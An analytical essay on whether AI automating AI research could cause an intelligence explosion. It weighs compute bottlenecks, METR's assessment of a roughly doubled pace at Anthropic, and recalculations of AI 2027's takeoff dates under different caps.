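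People also tend to confuse speed with value. METR (2026) explains in its survey of technical workers that these workers use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have found worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4x to 2x from that survey. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would halve the loop's strength to 0.28.

Some errors go the other way. METR (2026) studied software developers and found that its data lacked some of the keenest users of AI and the tasks where people expected AI to help most, so it concluded that its measured speedup was probably a lower bound. The fourfold figure also comes from staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models. If Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, each point was worth less than 9%.

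A larger problem is that staff are only one input to research, so research output rises less than their productivity does. Cunningham and colleagues mention this but don't account for it in their 9% figure. The table shows how strong the loop would be if staff really became four times as productive, for different rates of algorithmic progress and different weights on labour. It assumes that research inputs triple each year and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1.

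| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Labour is the only input | Labour has half the weight | Labour has a third of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3x | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

Only one combination is above 1, and it assumes that algorithms improved tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess in 2026, and that compute had no influence on research. Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's budget that compute has a weight of two thirds. With that weight, the loop would have been well below 1 at any of these rates, and weaker still if labour and compute are complements.

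Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't use surveys. Older estimates of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. The effect on total research is that gain multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. If the share is 10%, one point adds only 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would need to spend at least half of its research budget on running them.

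This result also depends on doubtful data, since the trade-off comes from a 2023 report that combined separate studies of older models. But it shows what would have to change for the loop to become self-sustaining. The share is probably rising fast, given that OpenAI's use of research compute for coding agents grew 100-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point is becoming more valuable. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which couldn't do any research work, so an average over 16 points probably understates the value of the latest one. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

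### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its use of AI for research. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic also tests each new model on making training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures.

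Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The speedup test has a similar weakness, because making a given program faster is a narrow task whose result is easy to check. If the code that trains Anthropic's models could be made 52 times faster, the company's engineers would presumably have found much of that speedup already.

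The share of research that Claude does with little direction is more relevant. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's figure of 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. This does not mean that research became 26% faster, because the figure does not measure how long people would have taken to do the same work or how much the work mattered.

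Anthropic was more cautious about its overall speed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, according to Benzinga (2026), it said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double the speed. It was less confident in that judgement than before because its models now scored too high on its most concrete tests for the results to show further progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report that METR was allowed to read. The central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

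Public benchmark results didn't show a clear break from the trend in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. The calibration predicts a roughly similar rise of 17.6 points a year, given the response of 6.5 and 15-fold annual growth in effective compute.

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, but the acceleration appeared to come from reasoning models. The first reasoning model came out months before Claude Code, so a change in method can speed up progress without much help from AI labour.

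### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

The best evidence of a newer acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's warning that a true figure closer to 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising.

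METR based the published estimate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4x.

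Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, and AI may be improving faster on these than on real work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also thought progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

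METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. These estimates allow a rough calculation of AI 2027's progress multiplier, which counts only algorithmic progress. Suppose that algorithms and training compute each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and that compute kept contributing as much as before. If the overall pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the part from algorithms rose from 0.5 to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the part from algorithms would have reached only 0.68 without AI. Algorithmic progress was then about twice as fast with AI as without it (1.4 ÷ 0.68), compared with the fivefold speedup AI 2027 gives its superhuman coder.

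A doubled pace of algorithmic progress is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues. At a feedback strength of 0.56, each 1% gain eventually grows to 2.3%. A loop that weak can't sustain itself, but it could still double the pace as long as people and chips keep adding new gains of their own.

Anthropic kept gaining from additional chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year, and Anthropic's spending on compute has grown much faster since 2023. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the doubled pace, but a company can also have more chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. AI labour may have been so useful partly because Anthropic had more and more chips for it to use. The doubled pace therefore doesn't show what the same AI could do with a fixed stock of chips.

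METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, but METR was not confident in its assessment and had changed its mind several times as it received more detail. The assessment also assumes that Anthropic will keep buying chips.

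Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that details of what drives the speedup would help other developers speed up too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

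### Why eight times the code brought only twice the progress

The company's engineers probably didn't do eight times as much useful work, because AI sometimes writes longer code than people do and makes it easy to build tools that nobody would have bothered with before. Staff impressions are no more reliable. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

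The reported doubling of research productivity, if real, could be enough to pass the threshold. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, a doubling is enough if it takes fewer than 4.5 ECI points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. But this calculation again treats the productivity of individual people as the output of the whole company.

A shortage of compute would also explain the gap. If labour has a third of the weight in research and the elasticity of substitution is 1, eight times the labour makes research go twice as fast on the same chips (8^(1/3) = 2). If chips are instead no constraint, but writing code used to take half of researchers' time, writing code eight times as fast speeds up research by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.8x. These results are so close that we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, so the figures don't confirm the compute objection.

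In the second case, people are the bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes, and they have more to review as the amount of code grows. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own.

Weak research taste could have a similar effect, since a company gains little from carrying out poor ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Choosing well between options at one point in a project is probably easier than deciding which project to start.

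Some of the effect may not have shown up yet. A model that Anthropic finished training in July does not include anything the company's AI discovered in September. Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7x in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Estimates based only on released models therefore lag behind what is happening inside the company.

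*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that AI progress cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the length of each cycle of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new generation always took three months to train, progress could still be faster than exponential, but not infinitely fast.

Better models will need less review and should have better taste, so those limits may ease without more chips. But a shortage of compute for experiments would get worse as the AI workforce grew. All of these explanations probably played some part in 2026, and only Anthropic has the data to work out how much each contributed.

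### A model that separates efficiency from capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, reaches a less sceptical result than Cunningham and colleagues. It divides AI research into many tasks that complement each other. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

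This avoids an odd feature of simpler models, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In those models, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do, and these tasks limit the whole. With infinitely efficient AI, research could go at most

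(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as with people alone, where a is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With the σ of 0.61 used in the paper, the limit is about 6x when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370x when it can do 90%. Getting near the limit takes a lot of AI labour, which on a fixed stock of chips can come only from greater efficiency.

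An explosion therefore requires both returns to be above 1. Each time cumulative research doubles, both the supply of AI labour and the limit set by the remaining human tasks have to more than double. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate is based on the growth of METR's time horizons and an assumption about how many research tasks take people a very long time.

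Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and an explosion occurs in 49%. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning everything else.

The 49% is consistent with a loop strength of 0.56 today. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much the AI of 2026 adds to research, whereas this model projects the long run, assuming AI keeps taking over tasks at the historical rate. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself while people still do most of the important tasks can become strong enough later.

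But the model leaves out experiment compute, and its central estimate for efficiency is so close to 1 that even a slight shortage of experiments would matter. The 49% is best read as the chance of an explosion if the compute objection is wrong.

### Whether the loop will get stronger

One reason for doubt is that AI agents seem to run out of ideas quickly. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, METR paid for agents to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest and compared them with human contestants, whose labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending in a run, while more spending on people continued to help.

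Cunningham compares this to picking apples. A picker quickly collects every apple within reach, and adding more pickers of the same height doesn't help. If that is right, running more copies of today's AI adds little, and progress depends on more capable models. But the agents' results come from a single run on a small model, so they show only what one system could do on one problem.

The opposite case relies mostly on how fast things changed in 2026. In the spring, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). By November, thezvi reports, Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x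 to 1.3x in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

Forecasters may have underestimated the change too. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If METR is right, by October 2026 one company was about two thirds of the way to a similar increase, although METR measured benchmark scores rather than effective compute.

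Extrapolating the share of research that Claude leads is less convincing. Companies hand over the easiest work first, so the share can rise quickly while the remaining tasks still limit the overall speed of research. Research would then speed up sharply only near the end, when AI could do the last few tasks. A modest speedup today is therefore weak evidence against a large one later. METR (2026) made a related criticism in its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, saying that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

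AI's growing share of the work doesn't show how much the work depends on chips. A shortage of experiments could keep the loop below the threshold even if AI takes over every task that people do now.

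## What AI 2027's dates become under different compute limits

AI 2027 ends with AI making algorithmic progress 2,000 times as fast as people could on the same chips. If a shortage of experiments kept the speedup well below that, superintelligence would arrive later, and the forecast's figures give a rough estimate of the delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland published no forecast with such a limit, so the dates below for a capped speedup are new calculations from their medians.

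### Capping the multiplier

The forecast estimates that humans working without AI would take 4, 19 and 95 years to cross the three gaps between its four milestones. The multiplier is 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 at those milestones. If it rises exponentially with the human-only years of work completed in each gap, the gaps take 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years.

The calculation below assumes that the multiplier follows the same path until it reaches a cap, here 30, and then stays there.

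1. Between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, the multiplier only reaches 25, so this gap still takes 0.40 years.
2. In the next gap, the multiplier rises from 25 to 30 during the first 1.5 human-only years, which takes 0.06 years. The other 17.5 human-only years pass at a multiplier of 30 and take 0.58 years, for a total of 0.64.
3. The last gap takes 95 ÷ 30, or 3.17 years.

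The whole route then takes 4.2 years. The table shows the results in years for other caps, assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario.

| Cap on the multiplier | To superhuman AI researcher | To superintelligent AI researcher | To superintelligence | Total | Date of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 | January 2028 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.9 | January 2028 |
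| 100 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.7 | November 2028 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 3.17 | 4.2 | May 2031 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 3.17 | 15.8 | 20 | Late 2046 |

A cap of 1,000 adds about three days, so Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that a plateau at that level would hardly change their story. A cap of 30 leaves the first step unchanged and delays the superintelligent AI researcher by only four months. About 90% of the delay comes in the last step, which accounts for 95 of the 118 human-only years.

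The caps of 100, 30 and 6 are close to the ceilings that the CES function gives when compute and labour have equal weight and ρ is −0.15, −0.2 and −0.4. A one-year takeoff lengthens to about twenty years at −0.4, which corresponds to Epoch's elasticity from American factories, and to about four years at −0.2, the low end of the range Davidson considers most likely.

These results are slightly too fast, because a real bottleneck would slow research before it reached its maximum speed. Suppose every human-only year of work also requires a fixed wait for experiments of one year divided by the cap. The total is then 0.85 + 118 ÷ cap years, or 2.0 years for a cap of 100, 4.8 for 30 and 20.5 for 6.

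### The forecast's survey fits almost any cap

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, after adjusting a poll of six people, that a tenth of the compute leaves researchers 40% of their speed. One can choose a CES curve with almost any ρ and then set α so that the curve passes through this point. For ρ = −0.4, the condition is

α × 0.1^(−0.4) + (1 − α) = 0.4^(−0.4)

which gives an α of about 0.29. On this curve, making the workers 30 times faster speeds up research 6.5-fold, close to the forecast's 7-fold. But the curve also has a ceiling of about 22x, far below the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 that AI 2027 needs later. The table does the same for other values of ρ. The last column uses each ceiling as the cap on the multiplier.

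| ρ | Fitted α | Speedup from workers 30 times faster | Ceiling | Years from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 7.8x | None | 0.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.34 | 7.1x | 208x | 1.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.29 | 6.5x | 21.6x | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 5.1x | 6x | 20 |

All four curves match the 40% exactly and the 7x fairly closely, yet they imply takeoffs lasting from under a year to 20 years. Asking about ten times less compute isn't enough to tell them apart.

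The 40% figure is also uncertain. At ρ = −0.4, using the poll's unadjusted median of 60% would raise the ceiling to about 115x, and using the lowest individual answer, 20%, would lower it to less than 4x.

### What could raise the cap

The calculation adds up the medians as if they were certain, which is why it gives 0.9 years when the published simulation takes 13 months. The 80% range for the last gap alone runs from 2.4 to 1 million human-only years. With a cap of 30, that becomes one month to 33,000 years. If the gap is at the low end, AI could cross it in five months even with a cap of 6.

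More chips would also raise the cap. In a CES function, tripling experiment compute triples the maximum speed. If experiment compute tripled every year from March 2027, which is slower growth than Dean projects for 2027, the takeoff would take 1.1 years with an initial cap of 100, 1.6 years with 30 and 2.8 years with 6. A low cap therefore leads to a takeoff of decades only if the supply of chips also stops growing, or if the extra chips don't allow more useful experiments because each experiment has to get bigger too.

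Better research taste could raise the cap even on a fixed stock of chips. In AI 2027, greater ability brings gains of 2.5x, 10x and 8x at the last three milestones. If all of these gains come from more informative experiments, a cap of 6x for researchers of ordinary ability rises to 15x, then 150x, then 1,200x, and the takeoff lasts about 1.2 years instead of 20.

Whether research taste can make experiments 200 times as informative matters more to AI 2027's schedule than the choice of ρ. If it can, the schedule holds even under a severe compute bottleneck. Otherwise, the schedule holds only if ρ is close to 0.

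### How the authors' newer model treats compute

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 forecasts for the superhuman coder's date and the takeoff with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model calculates the speedup at each moment from coding labour, experiment compute and research taste, instead of taking the multipliers from surveys and guesses. It also drops the estimates of human-only years.

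Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which must also be very fast and cheap. The model works in four steps.

1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The tasks are strong complements, so those that AI can't do yet limit the total. Extra coding labour also has diminishing returns, with a hundred times as much counting for about ten times as much.
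2. A CES function combines coding labour with experiment compute to give the rate at which the company gets experiments done. The median ρ is about −0.16, which is an elasticity of 0.87. Extra chips have diminishing returns too, so tripling experiment compute only about doubles its contribution.
3. The model multiplies this rate by research taste, or the value of the average experiment. A company staffed by top researchers gets 3.7 times as much from its experiments as one staffed by median researchers. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the people whose taste it surpasses.
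4. The result raises software efficiency, and each further gain takes more research than the last. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The second step sets a ceiling on how much coding alone can speed up research. With unlimited coding labour, the authors' 90% range for research speed is 2 to 201 times normal. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 20, close to the refitted survey's ceiling of 22x. Taste is outside the CES function, so better taste can speed up research beyond this ceiling until taste itself nears a limit.

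That describes the compute objection better than AI 2027's fixed multipliers do, because it shows which assumption allows a fast takeoff. But the assumption is a large extrapolation. The model measures taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher and assumes that each additional standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor. At its median settings, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable, before allowing for any limit. No human researcher is near that level, so nobody can check the figure.

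The model also fixes the shares of the company's chips used for training, experiments and running AI coders. A company that needed more experiments could move chips to them from other uses, so this assumption may exaggerate the bottleneck. The developers said they had not had time to work out the best division.

### Its takeoff is slower on average

With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, five years later than in the comparable version of the AI 2027 model. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the difference to experiment compute, which the old model left out, another year to slower growth in compute and staff, and a third to revised estimates of other parameters. The remaining two years come from smaller speedups before full coding automation, partly because the new model fixes a bug and accounts for diminishing returns to software research,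 which the old model ignored.

For the takeoff, the forecasters ask whether improvements in research taste could sustain acceleration without more coding or more chips. This "taste-only singularity" requires taste to improve faster than research gets harder. With Lifland's median settings, the singularity does not happen, and each doubling of the speedup takes about 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. The forecasters later calculated that the old simulation had behaved as if r were between 1.6 and 2.8.

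Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they accelerate at least as strongly as in AI 2027. The new model gives a 38% chance that takeoff from the superhuman coder onwards is as fast as AI 2027's median. Lifland's settings give a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years.

Lifland raised these chances to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and building chips, and the possibility that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo also expected a faster takeoff than the model gives, and he trusted its takeoff forecast less than its date for the automated coder.

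Growing compute makes very slow takeoffs less likely in this model, since a company whose software explosion stalls can still progress by adding chips. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends partly on when it starts. With settings that delay the automated coder until 2040, superintelligence takes another four years, mainly because compute is growing more slowly by then. Kokotajlo doubts this pattern and thinks a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because so many chips would have accumulated before it began.

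### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

In their simulation for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress means the amount that software and hardware together have recently produced in a year. They assume that software supplied half of that progress and hold compute fixed, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

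The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies working 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden expect this to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8. Their surveys and calculations mostly gave estimates between 10 and 28, but they chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

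The headline result depends mostly on the initial speedup. Even if research never accelerated beyond an initial 8x speedup, six years of software progress would take nine months. In their distribution, the initial speedup has about a 60% chance of exceeding 6x, almost the same as the chance they give for three years of progress in one year.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so their model has no ceiling on research speed. A ceiling slightly below 6x would rule out their 60% outcome. A ceiling of 30x would leave it possible, but ten years of progress in one year would require research to average 20 times its recent speed, which is close to the ceiling.

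By its creators' rough calculation, the earlier model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median. The newer model gives a higher chance, 38%, even though it includes a ceiling. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because compute also grows in the newer model.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

AI 2027's timeline was already on the early side of its authors' views when it came out. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

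The forecasts for full coding automation moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

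In August the AI Futures Project added a method that does not use time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the automated coder requires an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the present uplift were 1.2x, the same calculation would give May 2029.

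A third method extrapolates revenue, and all three gave similar dates. The team found this encouraging but acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen parameters to fit its existing views. Its medians became slightly earlier overall. Its forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't intervene.

Since August, the model has included the time needed to train new systems before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and how much better the best human researchers are than the median, which has the opposite effect. On their own, the two higher estimates would reduce the slowdown from about 20% per doubling to about 7%.

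How fast taste improves is also the biggest source of disagreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo about the takeoff, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland's median for it is 2.3 and Kokotajlo's is 3. With Kokotajlo's value and the other settings unchanged, each doubling would take about 11% less time than the last. Switching between their values is therefore enough to change whether the model's typical takeoff accelerates on a fixed stock of chips.

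In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. If AI 2027's takeoff starts in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's April median for the automated coder, it leads to superintelligence in about May 2029 without a cap and about September 2032 with a cap of 30.

### Reality compared with the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. METR's time horizons were slightly ahead of a typical path in the original timelines model, but they progressed at only 66% of the pace shown in the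 team's published graph, which contained an error.

The overall percentage depends on how one combines the measures. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute, which was mostly on schedule. By August, the team put the pace at 70–90%. At a 75% pace, full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027.

The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a single national effort in mid-2026, but it had not done so by August. The leading American companies were also closer together than AI 2027 had predicted.

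AI 2027's most relevant prediction for the compute objection is that AI would make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The team graded progress on this measure as well behind schedule, largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests a multiplier of about 2, with a wide range, which would put that one company on schedule. But Dean's projection for AI 2027 has the multiplier averaging 4 in the first three months of 2027, so staying on schedule would soon require much faster change.

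Extending the pace to the takeoff is less reliable. The team calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. This calculation stretches the whole scenario by the same factor, though the sources of progress change. Until full coding automation, progress comes from growing supplies of chips, researchers and AI assistance together, whereas AI 2027's takeoff relies on software alone.

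### What would test the takeoff

Benchmark scores, revenue, time horizons and coding uplift measure progress towards the superhuman coder. They can show whether AI is likely to automate coding in 2027 or in 2030, but not how high the multiplier could rise afterwards with a fixed stock of chips. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived on schedule in the summer of 2027, that might reveal little about the cap, because in the calculation with an abrupt cap, the first step takes 0.40 years with a cap of 30, a cap of 100 or no cap.

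A gradual bottleneck would be noticeable sooner. With a ceiling of 30x and the fixed wait for experiments described above, the superhuman AI researcher would have a multiplier of about 14 instead of 25. To detect this, a company would have to measure the speed of its algorithmic progress separately from the speed of its coding, and allow for the chips it had added in the meantime. If coding went 20 times as fast while algorithmic progress stayed at two or three times its normal speed, that would support a low ceiling on what coding labour can do, but it would not rule out a fast takeoff driven by research taste.

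Research taste is easier to test early. P-Zero Research is developing an evaluation of how well AI models choose and interpret experiments. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers, and the AI Futures Project raised its taste estimates partly because of this work. For a takeoff to follow AI 2027's schedule, taste must keep improving far beyond that level, and better choices of experiments must speed up progress with the same number of chips. When the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speeds within the next year. He also thought disputes about how to model the takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one parameter.
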